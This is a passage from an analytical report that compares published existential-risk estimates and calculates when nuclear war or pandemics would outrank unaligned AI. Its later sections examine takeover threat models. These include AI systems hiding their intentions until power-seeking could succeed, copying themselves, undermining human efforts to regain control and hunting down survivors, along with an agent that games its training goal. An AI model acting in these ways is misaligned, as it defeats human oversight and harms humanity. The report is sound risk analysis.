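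The second row combines very different hazards. Microbes from another planet might behave like a pandemic and leave survivors, but a permanent dystopia involves no collapse, so q doesn't apply to it. The EA Forum entry also notes that a catastrophe that creates suffering on an astronomical scale would be much worse than extinction, so some dystopias may not belong in a total that weights every outcome equally. Aird pointed out that the row covers only five kinds of hazard, so Ord must consider at least some of them much riskier than nuclear war. If they were equally risky, each would have a 0.4% chance, four times his nuclear estimate. Aird guessed that dystopias and nanotechnology might be the largest, but Ord's table gives no breakdown.

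If the nuclear split were applied to both rows, including engineered pandemics, the total would range from 14% at q = 0 to 48% at q = 1. Assuming the hazards are independent, this would imply about a 38% chance of at least one worldwide collapse this century, and nothing Ord has said suggests that he believes the chance is that high.

The named hazards' average mixture of extinction and collapse depends on the earlier assumption about engineered pandemics. Giving the unforeseen row the same mixture is therefore not a more neutral choice, because it repeats that assumption in a second row and adds no information. The unforeseen row's c would be about 0.4% if engineered pandemics stay fixed and about 4.5% if they are split like nuclear war.

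The most defensible approach is to leave both rows at their published values and report the total with and without them. At q = 0.1, the total is 17.8% with them and 13.3% without. If engineered pandemics follow the nuclear split, the total without the two rows ranges from 11.6% at q = 0 to 27.8% at q = 1. The rows are held fixed only because nobody has supplied a value of c for them, so recovery may still affect them.

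Disagreement about their overall size is easier to show. Participants at a 2008 conference gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction from nanotechnological weapons alone, more than double Ord's figure for everything in the "other" row. Pamlin and Armstrong put "uncertain" risks at 0.5%, compared with Ord's 3.3% for unforeseen ones. They thought the risks from a general collapse of the global system or bad global governance could not be quantified. Replacing Ord's 3.3% with their 0.5% lowers the total at q = 0.1 from 17.8% to 15.4%.

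## Finding the point at which AI stops ranking first

Unaligned AI ranks first in Ord's table, at 10%, but another hazard might rank above it if the chance of non-recovery is high enough. The calculations below are this report's own unless otherwise noted.

### The break-even value

Suppose the existential risk from AI, r_AI, stays fixed. Another hazard draws level with it when

e + c × q* = r_AI

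which rearranges to

q* = (r_AI − e) / c

Here q* is the break-even value. If q is higher than this, the other hazard ranks above AI.

Since q can't exceed 1, a hazard's existential risk can't exceed e + c. If e + c is below the AI figure, AI ranks above that hazard whatever the chance of recovery, so it makes sense to check this sum first. A hazard whose e is above the AI figure outranks AI even if survivors always recover.

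The table applies this to Ord's 10% for AI, using the splits from earlier sections.

| Hazard | Direct extinction (e) | Collapse (c) | Ceiling (e + c) | Break-even value (q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.55% | None |
| Climate change, mostly unrecovered collapse | 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.91% | None |
| Engineered pandemics, nuclear split | 1.67% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 0.5 |
| Engineered pandemics, mostly direct extinction | 3% | 3.3% | 6.3% | None |

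For nuclear war the formula gives a q* of 19.9, but a probability can't exceed 1. Even if civilization never recovered from a collapse, c would have to be about 10%, 20 times the value derived from Ord, for nuclear war to match AI. AI still ranks higher after applying Ord's factor-of-3 margin, since dividing his AI figure by 3 and multiplying both nuclear terms by 3 gives 3.3% for AI and at most 1.65% for nuclear war.

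Engineered pandemics could overtake AI, but only with a split that implies a 16.7% chance of a worldwide collapse from pandemics alone. In that case, the break-even chance of non-recovery falls to 0.2 if the AI risk is 5% and rises to 0.8 if it is 15%. If the AI risk is above 18.3%, AI stays first whatever the chance of non-recovery.

### Giving AI the same chance of non-recovery

Some AI disasters might also leave survivors who could recover. If AI has a direct extinction probability e_A and a collapse probability c_A, and the same q applies to both hazards, they draw level when

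e + c × q* = e_A + c_A × q*

so that

q* = (e_A − e) / (c − c_A)

AI ranks above the other hazard at q = 0 if e_A is larger than e. As q rises, the other hazard's total can reach AI's only if c is larger than c_A, and it does so at or before q = 1 only if e + c is at least e_A + c_A.

This version suits surveys that ask separately about catastrophe and extinction. If D is the chance of a disaster that passes the survey's threshold, and extinction counts as passing it, then D = e + c and c = D − e. The ceiling test then only requires comparing the two hazards' published chances of catastrophe. Here, q is the chance of never recovering from the catastrophe the survey describes, which may be much milder than the loss of industrial civilisation.

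### The 2008 conference survey

The 2008 figures quoted in earlier sections come from an informal survey reported in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). Participants at a conference in Oxford in July 2008 gave their best guesses about disasters before 2100. One threshold was a billion deaths, or about one in seven people alive at the time. The medians are below, with break-even values calculated against the 5% for AI.

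| Hazard | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction | Break-even value (q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% | – |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% | 0 |
| All wars, including civil wars | 30% | 4% | 0.04 |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 0.38 |
| All nuclear wars | 10% | 1% | 0.44 |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 1% | 0.5% | None |
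| All nuclear terrorism | 1% | 0.03% | None |

AI ties for first place here with weapons made using molecular nanotechnology, which would build machines out of individual molecules. Both have the same median for extinction, but the weapons have a higher median for a billion deaths, so any chance of non-recovery above zero would put them ahead. "All wars" would also overtake AI at a very low q, but it includes nuclear wars and isn't a separate hazard.

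Nuclear war would match AI at a q of 0.44, so nearly half of the nuclear wars that killed a billion people and left survivors would have to end humanity's prospects permanently. Both versions of the formula give this answer because the two AI medians are equal, which makes c_A zero.

The survey also asked about disasters killing at least a million people, for which the medians were 30% for nuclear war and 10% for AI. Using that threshold lowers the break-even value for nuclear war to 0.17, but a change in the ranking is no more likely, because recovery from such a war would also be much easier.

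Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". They gave no sample size and left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. They also expected biases such as the availability heuristic, people's tendency to overrate dangers that come easily to mind.

### The 2015 report

In *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, written for the Global Challenges Foundation, Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) chose twelve risks through a literature review, a survey of organisations and two expert workshops, and estimated the chance of an "infinite impact" from each. Aird lists their estimates for the next 100 years, including 0.005% for nuclear war, 0.01% for climate change, 0.01% for nanotechnology and 0–10% for AI.

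These figures can't be used to calculate a break-even value. An infinite impact includes collapse without recovery, so each estimate already contains an unstated q, and applying another would count non-recovery twice. Pamlin and Armstrong separately define an "infinite impact threshold", a disaster severe enough to start a chain of events that could lead to an infinite impact. The chance of crossing that threshold would be closer to D, but the listed figures don't measure it.

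Their report says that none of the twelve risks is likely to lead directly to an infinite impact. If e is therefore close to zero for nuclear war, the 0.005% is almost all c × q. Assuming q is 0.1 makes c 0.05%, and assuming it is 0.01 makes c 0.5%. So nuclear war could overtake AI only if the AI risk were below 0.5%, in the bottom twentieth of the 0–10% range. That range is too wide to show which risk ranks higher, and Pamlin and Armstrong called their numbers placeholders.

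The surveys are not independent of one another either. The 2015 report thanks both Ord and Sandberg for their contributions.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, provides better data. Its participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields, made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and then revised them. The institute offered prizes for good written arguments. The long-range forecasts can't be checked until 2100, so the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

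In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The nuclear medians come from 88 superforecasters and 13 nuclear experts. The AI medians, reported by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
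| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| **Break-even value for nuclear war** | | |
| If people always recover from survivable AI disasters | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| If the same q applies to both hazards | 0.14 | None |
| If people never recover from survivable AI disasters | 0.52 | None |

For the superforecasters, subtracting extinction from catastrophe gives a c of 3.926% for nuclear war and 1.75% for AI. With the same q for both, the break-even value is

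q* = (0.38 − 0.074) / (3.926 − 1.75) = 0.306 / 2.176 = 0.14

At that point, nuclear and AI catastrophes each carry an existential risk of about 0.63%. The order can change because the superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but much less likely to kill nearly everyone. Their estimates imply that about 2% of nuclear catastrophes and 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction.

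The experts' order never changes with a shared q, because their AI figures are higher for both catastrophe and extinction. Their order changes at 0.33 only if every survivable AI disaster is followed by recovery. If an AI system that seized control would never give it back, the last row is more appropriate, and the superforecasters' break-even value rises to 0.52.

Engineered pandemics are a weaker contender for first place here than in Ord's table. In a separate survey after the tournament, most participants answered questions about engineered pathogens, and the superforecasters' medians were 0.8% for catastrophe and 0.01% for extinction. The catastrophe figure is below their 2.13% for AI, so no shared q would put engineered pandemics ahead.

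A break-even value of 0.14 sounds close to the middle value of 0.1 chosen earlier, but the tournament's catastrophes need not cause a collapse. If humanity always recovers when there is no collapse, then

q after the catastrophe = k × q after a collapse

where k is the share of survivable catastrophes that cause a collapse. Even if k were 1, the middle value would give only 0.1, which is too low to change the superforecasters' order. With the high value of 0.5, k would have to be at least 28%, assuming it is the same for both hazards. Someone could reasonably believe both things, but they would have to be pessimistic about collapse as well as recovery.

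### Why subtracting medians is risky

The tournament's medians don't describe a single person's beliefs. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the chance of extinction at 2%, a second puts them at 4% and 0%, and a third at 10% and 1%. Their values of c are 0%, 4% and 9%, with a median of 4%. Subtracting the median for extinction (1%) from the median for catastrophe (4%) gives 3%, which is neither the median nor the mean of c.

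The experts' nuclear and AI medians also come from different panels, so the expert ranking may not match what either group believes. Nuclear experts, for example, might rate AI much lower than AI experts do. The superforecasters' ranking is easier to interpret because nearly all of them answered both sets of questions.

Expected risk also depends on mean forecasts, and the forecasts vary widely. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts all participants' forecasts into annual risks. For AI, the 5th and 95th percentiles correspond to about 0.0001% and 37% over the period from 2023 to 2100, and for nuclear war, to about 0.0007% and 4%. If one forecaster in twenty put AI extinction at 37% or more, those forecasters alone would raise the mean to at least about 1.9%, although the median is about 1%. Using means for every figure could move the break-even value in either direction,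 because the figures for catastrophe would rise too.

So the 0.14 shows that non-recovery could matter to the order on the superforecasters' figures, but the second decimal place means very little.

### Estimates from Metaculus

Metaculus asked its users about the loss of at least 10% of the population and the loss of at least 95%. In *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, Grilo (2022) used these forecasts to estimate extinction risk for the rest of the century. He joined the known points with straight lines to get the probability of each level of population loss, then multiplied these probabilities by the chance of extinction at each level. He derived that chance mainly from Rodriguez's guesses about survival, and it depended on whether the disaster also damaged infrastructure or the climate.

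| Hazard | Population loss above 10% | Population loss above 95% | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 9.6% | 7.2% | 2.84% |
| Nuclear war | 9.6% | 0.38% | 0.30% |
| Synthetic biology | 9.6% | 0.86% | 0.22% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.96% | 0.42% | 0.25% |
| Climate change and geoengineering | 1.6% | 0.016% | 0.011% |

If q applies to population losses of 10% or more, the existential risk from nuclear war exceeds AI's 2.84% once q is above about 0.27. If the same q also applies to survivable AI disasters, the two risks are equal only when q is almost 1, because AI and nuclear war have almost equal chances of causing a catastrophe.

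With the 95% threshold, by contrast, AI stays first at any q. If we take Grilo's extinction estimate and add every nuclear disaster that kills more than 95% of people but leaves survivors, the ceiling for nuclear war is about 0.5%, far below AI's 2.84%. This threshold is closer to the collapse that q was meant to describe. Nuclear war could take first place only if about a quarter of the disasters that killed between 10% and 95% of people permanently ended humanity's prospects. That share seems too high, because the range includes disasters that leave nine-tenths of the population alive.

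Grilo found that the Metaculus forecasts contradicted each other. Users put the chance of losing more than 95% of the population at 7.2% for AI but 4.16% for all causes together. Several experienced forecasters had also warned him against relying on the site's community predictions.

His straight lines create a smaller problem, because they spread the probability of centuries without nuclear war evenly across the whole band from 0 to 10%. As a result, about 18% of his nuclear extinction risk comes from disasters that kill less than a tenth of humanity. Removing that share would lower the nuclear figure from 0.30% to 0.25%, which wouldn't change the ranking.

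His later work affects the nuclear figure far more. The 0.30% equals about 4 in 100,000 a year, more than six million times the annual risk he estimated in 2024. The later estimate would barely change the ceiling at the 10% threshold, because c would rise as e fell.

### How the result moves with the AI figure

The break-even value, q*, rises by 1/c for every unit increase in the AI risk. With the superforecasters' nuclear figures, adding one percentage point to the AI risk raises q* by about 0.25. With the values derived from Ord, the same change would raise it by 2, enough to take it from zero to well above the maximum of 1.

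The next table compares each AI figure, taken as the whole existential risk from AI, with three sets of nuclear estimates. "Already ahead" means nuclear war outranks AI even when recovery is certain.

| Existential risk from AI | Ord's nuclear terms | Superforecasters' nuclear terms | Experts' nuclear terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (Fodor) | 0 | Already ahead | Already ahead |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 0.66 | 0.08 | Already ahead |
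| 1% (superforecasters, if AGI arrives by 2070) | None | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 3% (AI experts) | None | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 6% (AI experts, if AGI arrives by 2070) | None | None | 0.73 |
| 10% (Ord) | None | None | None |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour or change the world to a similar extent. Both conditional figures come from the survey after the tournament. The superforecasters who answered it had given an unconditional median of 0.225%, so assuming AGI by 2070 more than quadrupled their estimate. Among the AI experts who answered, the same assumption tripled the median from 2% to 6%.

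The 16 superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave a lower median for AI extinction, 0.088%. Combined with the whole group's nuclear figures, this gives a break-even value of about 0.004. That value is likely too low, because participants with better reciprocal scores tended to give lower extinction estimates in general, so their nuclear figures were probably lower too.

Participants made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

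Superforecasters and experts did less well on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both underestimated progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. Across that result and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

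This is a reason to put more weight on the AI figures that assume AGI arrives, and therefore to expect a higher break-even value. It doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction, because capable AI could arrive early and still be safe. The institute also found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of argument barely changed either side's views.

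### Does ranking inflate the top estimate?

All these comparisons use the AI figure as given. titotal (2026) argues in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* that the top entry in a ranking of very uncertain risks is probably a large overestimate because of the optimizer's curse. If every estimate contains random error, overestimated risks tend to rise to the top, so a first-place ranking is evidence of overestimation.

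titotal illustrated this with a simulation:

1. Draw the true probabilities of 100 threats from a power law, in which threats ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare. The lowest possible probability is 1 in 10 million.
2. Multiply each by a random error. About 68% of the time, the estimate is within a factor of 100 of the truth in either direction.
3. Rank the estimates and compare the top one with that threat's true probability.

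Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate of the top threat's probability was about 60,000-fold. In one run, the top threat appeared to have a 6.64% chance of wiping out humanity, but its true probability was 0.00002%.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the settings. Ranking ten threats instead of 100 reduced the overestimate to about 1,000-fold. Making the typical error ten times smaller divided it by about 100. The effect disappeared only when titotal combined several favourable assumptions, including a strong tendency to underestimate every threat.

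titotal took the size of the errors from the spread of expert forecasts. The power law has weaker support. Wars, earthquakes and terrorist attacks roughly follow one, but those patterns compare events of the same kind, whereas the model compares different kinds of threat. titotal thought this was the likeliest place for the argument to fail.

A general overestimate doesn't affect the order of AI and nuclear war, because dividing r_AI, e and c by the same number leaves q* unchanged. The order changes only if the AI figure needs a larger correction than the nuclear one. With Ord's nuclear terms held fixed, the break-even value depends on the extra correction to AI as follows.

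| Extra correction to AI | Existential risk from AI | Break-even value for nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | None |
| 10-fold | 1% | None |
| 20-fold | 0.5% | 0.9 |
| 50-fold | 0.2% | 0.3 |
| 100-fold | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 200-fold | 0.05% | 0 |

titotal also ran a version that bears directly on the size of this extra correction. Half the threats were "grounded", with typical errors of a factor of 10, and half were "speculative", with typical errors of a factor of 100. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, when in fact the grounded one was four times as dangerous. That implies an extra correction of about 700-fold, which would put nuclear war ahead of AI even with certain recovery. titotal noted that Ord's AI figure is only 100 times his nuclear figure, but didn't claim that Ord should reverse them, since that depends on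 how uncertain he considers each estimate.

One commenter objected that the parameters explained the results. In the main simulation, true risks mostly fell within two orders of magnitude while errors spanned eight, so the ranking was bound to depend mainly on the errors. titotal responded with a run in which the true risks varied by seven orders of magnitude and the errors were smaller. Repeating that run with the same settings still gave a median overestimate of more than 100-fold. Another commenter defended titotal, pointing out that considering more threats widens the range of true risks but also creates more chances for a large error.

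A different commenter argued that the model assumes its conclusion, because it contains almost no likely threats. The arithmetic supports this. With titotal's settings, each threat has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having a true probability above 1%, so the chance that any of the 100 threats does is only about 1 in 1,000. Someone who starts from that assumption would need very strong evidence to accept a 10% risk from AI, or even the superforecasters' 0.38%.

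The same commenter said that the model leaves out learning from evidence, and that several people had independently identified AI as a danger, often before anyone ranked the risks. titotal had already answered part of this objection, arguing that existential risk researchers form a close community and could have passed an early overestimate on to one another. Both accounts are plausible, and the simulation doesn't show which is right because it doesn't model how beliefs spread.

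The general argument is sound and a good reason to lower speculative estimates more than well-supported ones. But the nuclear estimates are not well supported either. Most of Ord's e comes from effects nobody has modelled, and published values of q differ by more than a factor of 1,000. If a high guess for q put nuclear war first, there would be the same reason to suspect an overestimate.

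## Whether AI should face the same test

The break-even calculations varied the chance of recovery for nuclear war and pandemics but mostly took the existential risk from AI as given. That is fair if AI disasters are permanent by nature, or if the published AI figures already allow for recovery. Most of those figures are for events defined as permanent, so readers can't see how much the author allowed for recovery.

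### Where permanence enters the estimates

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he got his 10% estimate by multiplying two chances. He saw about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If they do, he saw an 80% chance that humanity would stay in charge of its future. That leaves a 20% chance of losing control for the worse, and 50% × 20% = 10%. Ord described the 20% as the chance that humanity loses its "whole potential", so it excludes a temporary loss of control, and neither number is a chance of recovery.

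The 20% could therefore reflect different beliefs. Ord might think that AI systems would take control in 20% of cases and always keep it, or that they would take control in 40% of cases and people would regain it in half of them. Someone who holds the second view and then halves the 10% to allow for recovery has counted recovery twice.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out more of the steps. He estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 from six probabilities, each of which assumes the earlier steps have happened. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, and Carlsmith reported their medians from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

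| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand the uses of power | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
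| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** |

Carlsmith's last premise comes closest to a stated chance of non-recovery, but it is the chance that disempowerment would ruin the future if it were permanent. He gave it 95% and said he hadn't thought about it very much. The chance of permanence is part of the previous premise, where his 40% combines the chance that the problem spreads to nearly everyone with the chance that it never ends.

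In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, without publishing new values for the individual steps. His original total also varied widely, from about 1% to 40%, when he tried low and high values for the premises. The superforecasters' total is uncertain because they directly estimated it at 1%, about five times the product of their medians.

Multiplying the probabilities of the first four steps gives similar chances of a trillion-dollar AI disaster, 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters. They differ eightfold on the chance that such a disaster would grow into permanent disempowerment, and more than twofold on the chance that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Those two steps account for a factor of 19 in the 25-fold gap between the products of all six steps.

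Both columns also imply that people would avoid permanent disempowerment after most of these disasters, in 60% of cases for Carlsmith and 95% for the superforecasters. But the trillion-dollar threshold is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A disaster that barely met the threshold would leave industry running, so these figures can't provide a value of c for AI.

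Carlsmith said the superforecasters had changed his view somewhat, but not greatly. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he considered the last premise largely a matter of philosophy, where a good forecasting record is less relevant. The point about philosophy is reasonable for the last premise, but it is a weaker reason to discount their 5% estimate for permanent disempowerment, which is mainly a prediction about events. However, their record on such distant events is largely untested.

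The 2022 tournament has a different gap because its questions concerned deaths. If an AI system ruled nearly everyone forever but killed few people, the outcome would count as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction. If such an outcome is likely, the tournament's AI figures are too low for comparing existential risks, even if its participants judged the chance of mass death accurately.

### Why control might stay lost

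The main reason to treat AI differently is that a system in control could keep preventing recovery, perhaps forever. Nuclear soot would clear whatever the survivors did, and radioactive contamination, though hard to clean up, doesn't resist the people cleaning it. Carlsmith describes such contamination as passive damage and contrasts it with an adversarial relationship, in which AI systems would work to undermine any effort to stop them because losing power would make their goals harder to achieve.

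An AI opponent would also weaken Rodriguez's argument from scattered groups of survivors. Even the worst pandemic might miss a remote island, but an AI system that could find and suppress one group could probably do the same to the others, so having many groups would be little better than having one. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the 2022 forecasts, suggests that participants may have given AI the highest chance of causing literal extinction because it could hunt down survivors.

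Survivors of a nuclear war might have thousands of years to rebuild, but time would not necessarily help after an AI catastrophe, because an AI system with long-term goals would have a continuing incentive to strengthen its position. Carlsmith notes that the system might also be able to make backup copies of itself, and that biological weapons wouldn't harm it. Threats of retaliation might fail too, because there might be no obvious place to strike.

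Carl Shulman, who researches existential risk, argued in a discussion of Grilo's low estimate for nuclear war that near-term extinction makes up a far larger share of the total existential risk from AI than from nuclear war. In his view, most of the existential risk from nuclear war is indirect, including its effect on who builds powerful AI. In the terms used here, e is a larger share of r for AI, so changing q should have less effect.

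The superforecasters' tournament figures are consistent with this, but they imply that more than four-fifths of AI catastrophes would leave survivors. Shulman's comparison can be right even if extinction doesn't make up most of the risk from AI, and it doesn't show what would happen to the survivors.

Grilo accepted part of the asymmetry. He thought his argument about a successor species wouldn't apply if a powerful AI system killed everyone, because control over the future would then arguably be lost for good. His very low estimate of the chance of non-recovery therefore can't be used as q for AI.

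### Disasters that people could reverse

The argument for permanence is strong once a capable system controls nearly everything, but AI could do great harm without that much control. Carlsmith found it plausible that AI systems would steal money, manipulate people on a large scale or seize infrastructure, and that people would contain some of these cases, even quite harmful ones. Governments might respond with new laws or international bans. He noted that countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and that people have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons.

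These corrections could fail. If AI systems increasingly automate AI development, capabilities might improve faster than people can learn from failures. Safer systems might cost more or perform worse, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. A system with long-term goals might also behave well for years and seek power only when it was likely to succeed. Success in correcting weaker systems would therefore be limited evidence that people could correct stronger ones.

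Control could also be partial or contested. In Carlsmith's account, many competing AI systems could disempower humanity together, just as humans have disempowered chimpanzees without any one person ruling the world. But systems with conflicting goals might hinder one another, and other AI systems that still did what people wanted could help them. He considered cases in which people couldn't remove a hostile system but confined it and shared power with it. He thought this would already be dire and doubted it would last.

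In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes AI empowerment from human disempowerment and asks what would have to be true for the first to cause the second. The distinction matters for q because someone answering a survey about AI "taking over" might have in mind systems that run most of the economy while people can still change the rules. Recovering from that could be much easier than recovering from a takeover by armed systems that suppress all opposition.

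Some AI disasters might involve no takeover. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists several that Ord's 10% estimate may or may not include. A system might make a catastrophic mistake while trying to follow instructions, or destabilise nuclear strategy as a side effect of its intended use. If this started a nuclear war, the survivors would face the same conditions as after any other nuclear war, with no AI opponent, so the chance of non-recovery should be the same.

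The essay also quotes a passage from *The Precipice* about people gradually handing a larger share of power to AI systems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether people could deal with such problems as they emerge. They would have more time than in a sudden takeover, but there might never be an event alarming enough to make them act.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) questions whether AI systems would seek permanent control. Many writers infer that systems with very different goals will pursue power because it is useful for a wide range of goals. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but argues that much more is needed to show that systems would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness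 and other people's welfare.

To support a prediction of catastrophe, a system's goals would have to be badly flawed. The system would have to place far too little weight on avoiding human disempowerment, or so much weight on something else that it outweighed any harm to people. Thorstad gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. That system would be misaligned, but there would be little reason to expect it to overthrow anyone.

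Thorstad agrees that training can produce unwanted goals. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but where there were many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. He argues that such examples depend on very simple systems, and that language models understand human values much better. When he told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, its answer was that it would not infect everyone with tumours to speed up research.

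That conversation is weak evidence because a system can give the right answer about a hypothetical case and still act differently when it has real power. Thorstad acknowledges that misaligned systems may have incentives to deceive people. His more general point still holds. Anyone who estimates the chance of permanent disempowerment needs evidence for that degree of power-seeking, and including the word "permanent" in the definition doesn't provide it.

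However, most of this argument is about whether a takeover would happen, and it has less bearing on how long one would last. This is because a system that had already taken control of nearly everyone would have shown that it lacked the scruples that Thorstad's example of robbing banks relies on.

### Whether an AI-run future would be worthless

Under Ord's definition, permanent AI control might not be an existential catastrophe. As Carlsmith notes, Ord counts any new moral agents that people create as part of "humanity", so a civilisation of AI systems could in principle fulfil humanity's potential.

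Carlsmith considered several reasons for optimism. AI systems might be conscious and enjoy their lives, or might share some human values. Some people also expect all sufficiently intelligent agents to converge on the right goals. Carlsmith rejected this last idea, arguing that a system built to lose at chess would not start trying to win just because it became more intelligent. A more intelligent system might learn to cooperate with others for its own benefit, but it would have less reason to cooperate with people much weaker than itself.

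Thorstad lists other grounds for denying that a future without humanity would be catastrophic. Some philosophers think creating more happy people doesn't make the world better, so their absence is no loss. Others think future people might suffer, or that the beings who replaced us might be wiser and more numerous. These positions also apply to risks other than AI. Someone who thinks the absence of future people is no loss, for example, should reconsider how much weight to give extinction from a pandemic or a nuclear war.

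*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues more narrowly that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and AI systems that shared our goals might make better decisions. Carlsmith agrees that sharing power with AI may ultimately be right, but he wants people to choose it knowingly. His premise concerns disempowerment that nobody intended, so a voluntary handover to well-designed systems is poor evidence about how good the future would be after a hostile takeover.

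Most reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave the last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, a probability between 50% and 98%. Thorstad gave it 98%, although he put the chance of the preceding step, permanent disempowerment itself, at only 0.5%. So even a severe critic of the argument can accept its last premise.

The value of an AI-run future and the chance of escaping it need separate estimates. Replacing only Carlsmith's 95% for the last premise with the superforecasters' 40% would lower his 5.1% total to about 2.2%, because the future may still be good even if people never regain control. Replacing only his 40% for permanent disempowerment with their 5% would lower the total to about 0.6%, because people would usually avoid losing control for good.

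### Splitting the AI figure in two

The following calculation is not Ord's. It divides his 10% between AI systems taking control of humanity's future and AI causing a collapse that leaves survivors free to rebuild:

r_AI = (t × q_t) + (c_A × q_c)

where

- t is the chance per century of an AI takeover, including one that kills everyone;
- q_t is the chance that a takeover is permanent;
- c_A is the chance per century that AI causes a collapse without taking control;
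- q_c is the chance that humanity never recovers from that collapse.

Suppose t is 9.8%, c_A is 2% and q_c is 0.1, the middle value chosen earlier for other collapses. These inputs are invented, but they give Ord's 10% if every takeover is permanent. For simplicity, any permanent takeover also counts as an existential catastrophe here.

| Chance that a takeover is permanent (q_t) | Takeover part | Collapse part | Existential risk from AI |
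|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 8.8% | 0.2% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Lowering q_t, the chance that a takeover is permanent, from 1 to 0.5 nearly halves the risk. The chance of not recovering from an AI-caused collapse, q_c, matters much less. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 adds only 0.8 percentage points, which brings the total to 10.8% if takeovers are always permanent and 5.9% if half of them are. If collapse made up more of the risk, q_t would matter only slightly less. With a 9% chance of takeover, a 10% chance of collapse and q_c at 0.1, the same change in q_t lowers the risk from 10% to 5.5%.

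With q at 0.1 for the other hazards, lowering the AI estimate from 10% to 5.1% would reduce the century total from 17.8% to 13.4%. That reduction is more than three times the effect of moving from certain recovery to certain non-recovery for nuclear war, climate change and the other three small rows together. Whether AI control would be permanent can therefore matter more to the total than the disputes over coal, farming and nuclear winter.

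The ranking is less sensitive. At q = 0.1, engineered pandemics have an existential risk of 3.3%, and AI stays above them if at least 32% of takeovers are permanent. Also applying 0.1 to takeovers would put engineered pandemics first. But the 0.1 value came from estimates of how survivors would rebuild with nobody trying to stop them, so it is a poor guide to recovery from an AI takeover.

Extinction also sets a lower limit on permanence. If x is the share of takeovers that kill everyone, and p is the chance that survivors of the others never regain control, then

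q_t = x + (1 − x) × p

If half of takeovers kill everyone, q_t can't be below 0.5, even if survivors always regain control. If they regain it half the time, q_t is 0.75 and the risk from AI is about 7.6%. Engineered pandemics can rank first in this example only if fewer than a third of takeovers end in extinction and survivors usually regain control.

A q_t between 0.5 and 1 seems the most defensible if "takeover" means control over nearly everyone. Values near 1 suit systems that could suppress every group of survivors indefinitely, while values near 0.5 allow for systems that break down, fight one another or depend on people to maintain their machines. A much lower value would be reasonable if "takeover" also included temporary control of a few countries or industries, but t would then have to be higher, because such events are more likely.

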